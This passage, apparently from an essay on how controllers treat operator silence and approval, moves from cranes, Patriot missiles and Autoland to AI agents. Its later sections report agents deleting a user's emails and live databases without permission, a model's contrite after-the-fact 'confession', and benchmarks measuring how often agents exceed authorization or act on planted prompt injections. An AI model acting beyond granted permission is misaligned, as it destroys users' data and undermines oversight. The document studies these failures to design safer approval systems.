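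If nobody answers before holding becomes unsafe, the controller needs a fallback action. Engineers often choose stopping, which is right for most factory machines but can be dangerous elsewhere. A burning train that stops in a tunnel traps its passengers in the smoke, so it is generally better to drive it into the open if it can still move. A crane that stops with a load in the air leaves the load swinging if the wind rises, so setting the load down on clear ground is safer. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. The fallback action must end in a state that will stay safe without further help, and the controller must start it early enough to finish.

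The remaining option is to proceed with the original action. This is reasonable if a mistake would be easy to undo, or if waiting would do more harm than a mistake. To compare waiting with proceeding, the designers need to know how likely it is that a silent operator would have objected.

### The chance of an objection behind the silence

Let q be the probability that the supervisor would object to a lift after looking at it properly. Let a be the probability that the supervisor is available, and v the probability that an available supervisor who would object does so in time. A veto requires all three conditions, so its probability is q × a × v. Otherwise the crane receives no response, which happens with probability 1 − qav.

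An unwanted lift meets silence when the supervisor would object but no veto arrives. The probability of this is q − qav, or q(1 − av). Dividing it by the probability of silence gives the chance that a silent supervisor would have objected:

P(objection, given silence) = q(1 − av) / (1 − qav)

Suppose the supervisor would object to 5 per cent of lifts, and an available supervisor vetoes 80 per cent of those in time. The software assumes that the supervisor is available 90 per cent of the time. In fact the firm has given this person two more desks to cover, and the true figure is 30 per cent. In 10,000 lifts:

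| | Assumed availability, 90% | True availability, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the supervisor would object to | 500 | 500 |
| Vetoes that arrive in time | 360 | 120 |
| Unwanted lifts that meet silence | 140 | 380 |
| All lifts that meet silence | 9,640 | 9,880 |
| Chance of an objection, given silence | 1.5% | 3.8% |

Both percentages are small, but they lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an unwanted lift costs the yard an average of 20,000 in damaged materials and lost work, and holding the load until someone answers costs 500. With the assumed availability, proceeding has an expected cost of about 290, so the software proceeds. With the true availability, the expected cost is about 770, so the crane should wait. Compared with waiting, proceeding costs the yard about 27,000 more for every hundred lifts where the operator does not answer.

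The break-even point is an availability of about 64 per cent. The availability estimate affects the decision only if waiting costs between about 210 and 1,000. Below that range, the crane should wait even if the supervisor is certainly at the desk, because one veto in five still comes too late. Above it, the crane should proceed even if nobody is at the desk. Designers can use these limits to check whether better monitoring of the operator would change any decision before they pay for it.

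The length of the veto window matters as much as availability. If the window were so short that an objecting supervisor managed to veto only 20 per cent of the time, the chance that a silent supervisor objected would be 4.0 per cent, even if the supervisor were always at the desk. That is slightly higher than the chance with a supervisor who is away 70 per cent of the time but has a longer window.

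A veto rule also makes it hard to correct a false estimate that the supervisor is available, because a supervisor who agrees and one who has gone home both do nothing. If the supervisor was either there for all of ten lifts or away for all of them, ten silent lifts in a row should lower the estimated probability of availability only from 90 to 86 per cent. Under a consent rule, the supervisor has to answer yes or no. If an available supervisor does this in time for 80 per cent of requests, three unanswered requests lower the estimate from 90 to 7 per cent, so the software would soon have evidence of a problem.

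The same reasoning shows when it is worth asking again. If the supervisor is actually available 30 per cent of the time, and is either present for both requests or absent for both, a second silence lowers the chance of an objection only from 3.8 to 3.6 per cent. Silence from a deputy who is available 90 per cent of the time, and who would object to the same lifts, lowers it instead to 1.1 per cent, which is enough to justify proceeding. This works only if the two silences have separate causes, because the deputy's silence adds no evidence if a single network failure has cut off both desks.

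The formula also assumes that the supervisor is equally available for good lifts and bad ones. This is often untrue, because an accident in the yard could both make a lift unwise and draw the supervisor away from the desk. Silence would then be more worrying than the formula implies. The cost figures are also guesses, and few people would accept such a calculation for a load passing over a public walkway, where someone could die.

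### Planning around people who may not answer

The crane's calculation deals with one request at a time. A robot that is likely to need help several times should also consider whether to ask and whom. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) presents a planning model for these decisions.

It extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard tool for planning when a robot cannot be sure of its own situation. A POMDP lists the possible states, such as the robot's location, and the actions the robot can take. It also specifies the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each sensor reading in each state, and the reward or penalty for each step. The robot keeps a probability for every state, updates these with each reading, and follows the plan with the best expected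 total of rewards and penalties.

Rosenthal and colleagues model a person as another source of observations for a robot. The robot can ask the person where it is, and the model accounts for how likely they are to answer (their availability) and to be right (their accuracy). They call this model a HOP-POMDP, where HOP stands for "human observation provider".

An invented example shows how the two numbers affect a plan. A delivery robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that it is in corridor A and a 40 per cent chance that it is in corridor B. Going the wrong way wastes ten minutes, so acting on its best guess would waste four minutes on average. Asking someone in a nearby office takes one minute. That person is available 70 per cent of the time and gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time.

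- With an answer, the robot follows it and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of one minute.
- Without an answer, the robot is back to its own guess, for an expected loss of four minutes.
- Asking therefore costs 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.9 minutes, which is better than four.

If the person were available only 30 per cent of the time, asking would take 4.1 minutes, and the robot should not ask. A planner with these figures can also choose a longer route past an office where somebody usually answers, which it would have no reason to do if it assumed everyone was always available.

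The robot has to learn how often people are available and how accurate their answers are, because nobody can list these figures in advance for a whole building. Earlier methods ran many candidate models side by side and relied on a person who was always available and always right to eliminate the wrong ones. That takes too much computation for a robot at work, and nobody is always available and always right. The algorithm from Rosenthal and colleagues keeps a single model, updates its estimates as people answer or fail to answer, and recalculates the plan only when those estimates have changed significantly. The robot sometimes has to ask people questions mainly to find out whether they are there. In the researchers' tests, the estimates came close to the true values.

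This model handles silence well. When a person does not answer, the robot remains as unsure of its location as before and lowers its estimate of that person's availability. It never treats silence as a yes. But the model covers people who supply information, and the crane's supervisor also gives permission. Unlike an answer about a corridor, which is right or wrong, a refusal is a decision that the crane has to obey even if its own calculations favour the lift. A designer who used the model for approvals would have to add a rule that the controller must not act without a required approval, however confident it is.

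### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The operator's permission to fire was at issue when Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot (control by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it (control by veto).

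Patriot's engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A veto rule made sense for Safeguard because very few objects there were friendly and a nuclear attack would leave no time for discussion. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where an operator has far more reason to object. The Army at first told its units not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

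On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They launched the missile themselves, rather than failing to veto an automatic launch. US Central Command found that they had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

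A minute is more than 20 times the average takeover time in the driving experiments, but it was too short for this crew to find out the software was wrong. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

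The crew could not have known that waiting was safe. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, a delay could have killed them. Switching off the radar might have been a fallback action, since such a missile homes in on radar signals, but the troops they were protecting would then have had no cover against ballistic missiles.

The way Patriot's software treated silence contributed to the error. Patriot sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and its criteria for a hostile missile included the lack of an answer, which a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would also meet. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because its transponder's power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq.

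Eleven days later, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Hawley, the accident resulted from a precaution commanders took after the loss of the Tornado. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. When a ballistic missile appeared on the display, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The precaution had made the order to ready the launchers an approval to fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

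The official account is different. According to Central Command's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the command centre ordered two launches. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference and thinks the interceptor found the jet with its own seeker after launch. The order in the summary may be the one he describes, but the accounts differ on whether anyone intended to fire. Hawley's account explains more, because the summary gives no reason for the operators' mistake, but he published it 14 years after the event.

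In Central Command's version, the matching reports from the three sites made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were tracking the same hostile missile. Asking someone else for a second opinion is worth much less when that person is looking at similar equipment with the same fault or has already heard the first opinion.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, refused to let it fire without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The rule was a response to decisions made too quickly, but Hawley objects that a ballistic missile often arrives before such an authorisation could. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have done.

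The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With that many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification would eventually lead Patriot to hit a friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator oversight and control. It also rated eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, which is a good reason to keep the automation for heavy missile attacks.

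A rule that let Patriot fire at ballistic missiles when the operator does not answer, but required consent for slower targets, would depend on the software identifying the threat correctly. In the F/A-18 case, the display showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Giving operators more control also helps only if they can use it. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. In the crane's formula, v is then close to zero, so an operator's silence should count for little more than an empty cabin's.

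### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighters

Some emergencies leave no time for even a well-trained operator to decide. A fighter pilot in a hard turn can black out as the acceleration drains blood from the head, and may not recover before the aircraft hits the ground. Other pilots fly into the ground while conscious, because they are concentrating on a target or have lost their sense of which way is up. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to prevent both kinds of crash.

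The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map to calculate the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. If the pilot has not pulled up by then, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and hands back control. The pilot can override it, but it does not ask for permission first because the pilot would have no time left to answer.

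The costs are also far more one-sided than the crane's. Suppose an unnecessary pull-up spoils a training exercise and costs 20,000, while a crash costs 30 million and probably kills the pilot. Even if pilots would have objected to 95 out of every 100 activations, acting would cost 19,000 on average each time, and doing nothing would cost 1.5 million, excluding deaths. The manoeuvre also suits automation because it takes the aircraft away from the hazard, usually into empty sky, and lasts only a few seconds.

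Frequent false activations would still do harm, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Waiting until the last moment avoids most false activations and makes inaction stronger evidence that the pilot is not alert. A pilot who has not pulled up ten seconds before impact may be flying an attack, but an alert pilot would almost never wait until recovery was barely possible. The system can therefore act on inaction at that point without a camera or a heart monitor.

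MCAS, the software in the two 737 MAX crashes, also acted without approval, but it relied on a single sensor, which was faulty, pushed the nose towards the ground and resumed after the pilots had corrected it. Acting without approval is much easier to justify when the evidence is reliable, the action moves away from danger and the operator can cancel it permanently. Ground-collision avoidance also depends on the accuracy of its map, and it cannot protect a pilot from a mast or cable that the map omits.

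### Garmin Autoland takes over from two conscious pilots

Garmin's Autoland system is designed to land a small aircraft when the pilot cannot. It chooses an airport, broadcasts its plan by radio, flies the approach and stops the aircraft on the runway. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, with two pilots on board who were both still able to fly, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025).

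The aircraft, a Beechcraft King Air B200, was flying from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. Buffalo River Aviation, which managed it, said that the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The company's statement, quoted in The Air Current, said that an automatic emergency descent and Autoland "automatically engaged exactly as designed" when the cabin altitude, a measure of how thin the cabin air is, passed safe levels. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

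Early reports that the pilots were incapacitated were wrong, and the company attributed them to the system's automated messages. In a statement carried by AIN, it said the crew "consciously elected to preserve and use all available tools" in an unpredictable emergency. In other words, the pilots left Autoland on because they judged that to be the safest course. Their silence meant they agreed to let the system fly, but someone outside the cockpit could have learned this only from the pilots.

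By one standard the system made an error, since it replaced two people who could have landed the aircraft, but it was probably still right to start. At 23,000 feet, a person without extra oxygen has only minutes of clear thinking left and often does not notice the decline. An on-screen question would be unreliable, because a pilot short of oxygen may confidently answer that all is well. Cabin pressure is a proxy signal that reveals the danger before it affects the pilots, so a controller can act before they stop responding. If they have put on their oxygen masks and can switch the system off, a mistaken takeover does them little harm.

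This argument depends on the override working and on Autoland landing about as safely as the crew would have, and one good landing is weak evidence for either. The account that Autoland started automatically also comes from the aircraft's operator, which has an interest in how the flight looks. Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the system "was activated", but it did not specify how, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the NTSB was still collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation.

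The automated messages are harder to defend than the takeover. Low cabin pressure is a good reason to descend and land, but it does not mean that the pilots are unconscious. Controllers had lost radio contact and presumably had little other information. The false report seems to have done no harm, because clearing the airspace and sending ambulances was sensible either way. On another flight, a false report could lead controllers to stop calling a crew who needed help with a second problem. Reporting the crew's condition as unknown would have been accurate and would have given controllers a reason to keep calling the cockpit.

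## How AI agents lose or misread a person's approval

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and ordinary software carries them out. The agent often acts on permission that a person gave hours earlier in a sentence or two. Its operator model therefore has to include what the person approved, what they refused and which decisions they kept for themselves.

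### Where an agent keeps an approval

The simplest place to keep a user's instructions about approval is the context, the text that the model reads before each step. It also contains the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. If the user writes "ask me before you delete anything", that sentence makes the model less likely to attempt a deletion, but no other part of the system checks whether the user has agreed.

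A permission setting is stricter because it applies whatever the model writes. The harness, the software that passes the model's requests to tools, can allow, block or ask about whole kinds of action. But a setting that permits deletions in a folder applies equally to a temporary file and to somebody's thesis.

The harness can also keep a record of each decision, such as the user's approval at 2.05 p.m. to move 40 particular messages to the bin. It then carries out a deletion only if it finds a matching approval.

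Most agents on the market combine several methods. Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 deployed systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Of these, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the task, and 14 accepted written policies. Many of those policies are plain sentences that the model has to interpret and follow, which Wang and colleagues consider no better than asking the agent to promise to behave.

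### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email, calendars and files, deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that she had told it "Confirm before acting". According to TechBriefly (2026), her full instruction was to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox before she connected it to her larger, real one. Krebs on Security (2026) describes her screenshots, which show the instant messages she sent ordering it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

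The apparent cause was context summarization. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task nears the limit, the harness replaces the older text with a summary. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that this process removed the instruction to wait.

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a different agent inspired by OpenClaw, explains how this can happen. A summary may omit a constraint that the user stated early on, without any sign that it is missing. The model then continues from the faulty summary and no longer has the original text to correct it. Deleting the oldest messages is cruder and even riskier, because users tend to state their rules at the start. Omission from a summary fits what happened to Yue, although press reports are weak evidence of what occurred inside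 the software.

Losing the user's rule during compression would also explain why the problem did not appear in the test inbox. Suppose an agent can read 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, and its harness compresses the context when it reaches 75 per cent of that limit, the threshold that SemaClaw uses. If each email takes 500 tokens, a test inbox of 100 emails uses 50,000 tokens and never triggers compression. An inbox of 2,000 emails uses a million, so the harness has to compress at least six times. If each summary has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the rule, the rule has about a 74 per cent chance of surviving all six.

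SemaClaw reduces this risk by adding its standing rules back to the context after each compression. This protects rules the user has saved in the right file, but an instruction typed mid-conversation is still lost if the summary omits it. Even a rule that stays in the context works only if the model follows it. Yue's order to stop had the same limitation, because the model had to read the message and comply. Shutting down the program does not require the model's cooperation.

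### Access mistaken for permission

An agent may also treat its ability to do something as permission to do it. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a database belonging to the software company PocketOS and later produced a "confession".

The agent's confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, from the text in its context. By then, that text includes the deletion and perhaps an angry question about it. The model can usually produce a plausible, contrite account whatever the cause. The commands the agent issued, the credentials it used and its permission settings at the time would be much better evidence.

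Such evidence can also point to a fix. In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during development work. Removing that access would have prevented the deletion, whatever the model inferred about its permission.

### The October 2026 authorization benchmark

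In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench, a set of tests to measure how often agents exceed their permission. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had done something its user had not authorised. For each case, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions would exceed the permission. In one task, the user lets the agent diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Posting on the forum from the user's account is outside the permission, even if the post leads to the right answer.

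The researchers expanded these cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The test environment did not block the unauthorised action, but the agent could always complete the task without it. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any proposal that went too far. The researchers ran every task once in each of 24 configurations, which combined four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a human who checked 100 runs agreed with 97 per cent of its verdicts on authorisation.

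The main results use different sets of runs, which is why the figures quoted from the benchmark differ.

| Runs compared | Share that went beyond the user's permission |
|---|---|
| All 6,864 runs | 19.2% |
| Lowest and highest of the 24 configurations | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Ordinary pressure and malicious instructions, in 87 matched pairs of tasks | 23.5% and 17.6% |
| With and without direct harm, in 91 matched pairs of tasks | 17.9% and 20.8% |
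| Agent asked the user before finishing, and agent did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

The figures of 23.5 and 17.6 per cent do not average to 19.2 because they cover only the tasks that the researchers could match. The last row covers every run. Agents asked before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs, and weighting that row's two rates accordingly gives 19.2 per cent.

The malicious instructions were prompt injections, text planted to manipulate an agent that reads it. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, such as a message from a colleague or something in a file that made the extra step look useful, probably because they recognize an injected command as an attack but see a helpful shortcut as part of the job. Security filters that search for attacks would miss these shortcuts.

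Overall, agents took unauthorised actions about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3 per cent of runs) as at high effort (19.1 per cent). Even among completed runs, 19.1 per cent included an unauthorised action. The harness sometimes made a larger difference. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in 13.5 per cent of its runs in one harness and 18.9 per cent in another.

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, and ordinary errands may contain fewer such situations. Their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its permission in one is therefore too strong. On the other hand, the judge checked only for the unauthorised actions specified for each task, so it would have missed others. The benchmark is better for comparing configurations than for predicting how often an agent will exceed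 a particular user's permission.

The lower rate among agents that asked is encouraging, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area. Asking may not have caused it, though, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to see. The simulated user also always answered and refused every improper request, whereas a real user may be away or may approve a request without reading it.

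### Too little asking and too much

An agent that asked about everything would rarely exceed its permission, but it would be of little use. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, therefore measured both errors in ten models. The benchmark contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model has to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and their majority view served as the reference. Four of the models show the range:

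| Model | Acted when the majority would not have | Did not act when the majority would have |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Flash-Lite was the most cautious of the four models and Sol was much bolder, but caution does not explain every difference between them. GPT-OSS-20B made both errors more often than Claude Sonnet 5, so a better model can make fewer of both at once.

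Some of these errors are differences of opinion. The students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. In 12 scenarios the proposed action went beyond what the user had asked for, and in 8 of those most students would still have gone ahead. The models were far stricter about such actions when they only had to judge them.

Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 per cent to 4.2 per cent. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways. For example, the second did not show the proposed action or mention permission. But a developer who tests an agent by asking it whether an action needs approval will probably overestimate how often it asks in use.

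Clear rules helped a lot. The three models that Pochampally tested were between 97.3 and 100 per cent accurate when a written policy determined the right decision. A user who writes "never delete anything permanently without asking me" is therefore much better protected than one who expects the agent to infer the rule, as long as the instruction stays in the agent's context.

Whether an agent acts on a yes also depends on how it worded its question. Pochampally answered the agents' questions with a fixed "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents acted in 117 of 120 cases after simply asking for permission, but in only a third of cases after asking about timing. If an agent asks "Shall I send this now or wait until Monday?", a yes could mean either, so an agent that acts on it has to guess.

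People complain publicly more often that agents ask too little than that they ask too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents handling a task badly, and found 6,623 instances. Of these, 7.5 per cent described agents doing work outside the task, 4.2 per cent taking a consequential action without permission, and 1.2 per cent asking needless questions.

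Complaints about a missing question outnumber complaints about an unnecessary one by more than three to one. This does not mean that agents fail to ask three times as often as they ask needlessly, because few people write a post when an agent asks them something twice. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported each kind of failure and how many survey participants had experienced it.

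### Rejections that did not stop the work

Even when a person clearly answers a model's clear question, the software around the model can still lose the answer. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for both rejected work that went ahead and approved work that never happened.

In the first test, three models each handled 100 cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. These results are much better than those on AuthorizationBench, probably because the models were given an explicit decision and did not have to infer an unstated limit.

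The software around the models did worse. The researchers examined public workflows on n8n, a platform where people connect steps such as "draft a reply", "wait for approval" and "send". They selected 100 and ran them with the same content and both decisions, intercepting the output so that nothing reached the outside world. In 59 workflows they could make a fair comparison. Rejection stopped the action in 55 of them, and in four it did not:

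- One sent a response to a customer.
- One queued a video for production.
- One published a social media post.
- One followed its rejection branch correctly, but that branch recorded the item as "Approved".

The first three waited for an answer and then continued without checking what it was. In the fourth, changing the word "Approved" to "Pending" fixed the fault. All four contained a visible approval step, so an inspector who checked only for its presence would have passed them. Someone who clicked "Reject" would have had good reason to think the workflow had stopped.

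Four of the 59 workflows, about 7 per cent, were published with a reject button that has no effect on the action it is supposed to prevent. Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so this percentage does not estimate how common the fault is.

Agents can also fail to carry out actions that a person has approved. In tests of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, it carried out none of the 672 rejected actions, but after a pause it also failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved ones. It had saved the approvals and the business data but lost the instruction to return to the unfinished step. Google's agent development kit lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in a single reply, but not when they arrived separately. These errors can cause harm even though the agent does less than it should. For example, a customer may still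 receive and have to pay for an order that someone agreed to cancel.

An approval can remain in effect after the reasons for it no longer hold. In tests of another framework, Agno, the user approved a bank transfer provided that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the agent still made the transfer in all four cases where the user had approved it. In four more cases, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved another, but the framework carried out the first before processing the new message. OpenClaw apparently lost a rule that existed only as text. In Agno, the user's change of mind was available as text, but the framework acted on an outdated approval stored in the harness.

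### Approval by reflex

Even software that enforces every decision can't detect whether the person thought about it. Wang and colleagues say a single programming task can produce dozens of approval requests, most of them harmless. The programmer gets used to clicking "Allow", much as a train driver gets used to pressing a vigilance button. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that people click through more than 90 per cent of browser security warnings, but that research is older and concerns a different kind of prompt. There is little direct evidence on how users' attention to agents' requests changes over months.

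Suppose a user would refuse 2 per cent of an agent's requests if they read them, but approves every request they don't read.

| Share of requests the user reads | Chance that an approved request is one they would have refused |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 1.6% |
| 0% | 2.0% |

An approval from someone who reads a fifth of the requests is therefore only slightly better evidence than no approval, but the harness records the same click in each row.

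Users can set rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

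One group of participants approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Rules set in advance |
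|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts for unrequested actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

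Why they approved so many is less clear. People who had chosen "never" did not see a prompt, so those who saw one may have been more permissive to begin with. This cannot be the whole explanation, because 60 per cent of all the unrequested actions in their group went ahead, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed each action individually. Setting rules may have made people feel protected and therefore less careful, but the experiment did not test that.

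The results do not show approval fatigue either. The group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of the unrequested actions, the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue. But the study took participants about 11 minutes on average, which is hardly long enough to form a habit. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups are less comparable than in a fully randomised trial.

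Not every approval of an unrequested action was a mistake. All 31 people in the rules group who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes, perhaps because it seemed sensible. If a user considers an action and says yes, that is a real approval even if they never asked for the action. But the log entry is the same whether the user considered the action or approved it reflexively.

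A pattern of entries in an approval log is more informative than a single entry. If a user has approved 500 requests in a row, most of them within a second, the firm should not claim that a person reviews the agent's work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for banks under which a claim about how independently an agent works fails if the approval logs show that users accept requests reflexively.

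Having a model screen the requests seems more promising than asking users to write rules. In Yan's experiment, the screening model cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and still referred all seven unrequested actions to the user. But the set of actions was small and scripted, and an attacker who can manipulate the agent with planted text may be able to manipulate the screening model too.

### Keeping approvals outside the context

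The harness can prevent most of the other failures if it stores each approval itself and checks it immediately before acting. For an agent that wants to delete emails, the process could work like this:

1. The model requests the deletion. The harness saves the exact request under its own number, marks it "pending" and suspends the action.
2. The harness shows the user which messages the agent would delete and whether the user could get them back.
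3. The user approves or rejects the request, and the harness saves the decision under the same number.
4. Just before deleting anything, the harness checks that the status is "approved", that the request has not changed and that any conditions still hold.
5. The harness deletes the messages once, confirms that they have gone from the mailbox and marks the request "done".

SemaClaw follows a similar process until the person decides. It pauses the agent before an action that needs consent and gives each request a unique identifier, so the person's answers don't get mixed up when several agents are waiting. The request is stored outside the model's context, so compressing the conversation cannot erase it.

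The last two steps deal with the failures that Deng and colleagues found in their audit. They recommend that the software preserve the latest decision, its conditions and any unfinished work until there is evidence that the work is complete. When the user approves one cancellation and rejects another, the harness has to store both decisions, finish the first cancellation and keep blocking the second. When the user withdraws an approval, the harness has to revoke the stored approval before it does anything else.

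The harness should proceed only when a request's status is "approved". If it proceeds whenever the status is anything other than "rejected", it will also let through requests that are still pending or whose records have disappeared. Each approval also has to apply to a single action. Permission to move 40 newsletters to the bin should not cover moving 200 messages, or permanently deleting the same 40.

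If nobody answers, the harness should eventually mark the request "expired", never "approved", because, as in the crane's case, a person who didn't answer might have objected if they had seen the request. Waiting also does less harm in most office work than it does for an aircraft in flight. The agent can leave an email as a draft and continue with tasks that don't depend on the answer.

A user who wants the agent to proceed without an answer can authorise that in advance for a specific kind of action, such as declining meeting invitations that clash with a holiday. The harness can store this as a standing permission with its own limits and end date, so that it acts on the user's decision and doesn't treat silence as approval. If the user answers after a request has expired, the harness should show an updated request, because permission can go out of date, as sensor readings do.

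An agent should not treat a user's activity as an answer to a request for approval. In SemaClaw, any interaction by the user keeps the session open, so a slow decision doesn't end the task. That is a sensible use of activity, but a user who scrolls through a request or replies about something else has not approved it.

This arrangement protects only the actions that pass through the harness. If an agent can find a database password in a file and connect directly, nothing checks for an approval. The harness should therefore hold the credentials and use them on the agent's behalf. It also has to recognise what each tool does. When Yan tested a model that sorted 120 tools by their consequences, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked, and stopped 4 per cent of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the share of missed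 tools to 11 per cent, but unnecessary prompts raised the other error rate to 7 per cent.

These measures don't make people read more carefully, so designers also have to limit how often the agent asks. Grouping similar actions into one request helps, although people are likely to skim a list of 200 emails. Making actions reversible is often better. If the agent moves emails to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, it may not need approval for each one, and the user can focus on permanent deletions.

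## Feedback that keeps the operator model accurate

An operator's attention can shift within a second, unlike a stored approval, which stays correct until somebody changes it. A controller that depends on an attentive operator therefore needs continual evidence that the operator is paying attention, and a way to get more when that evidence stops arriving.

### Better evidence about the operator

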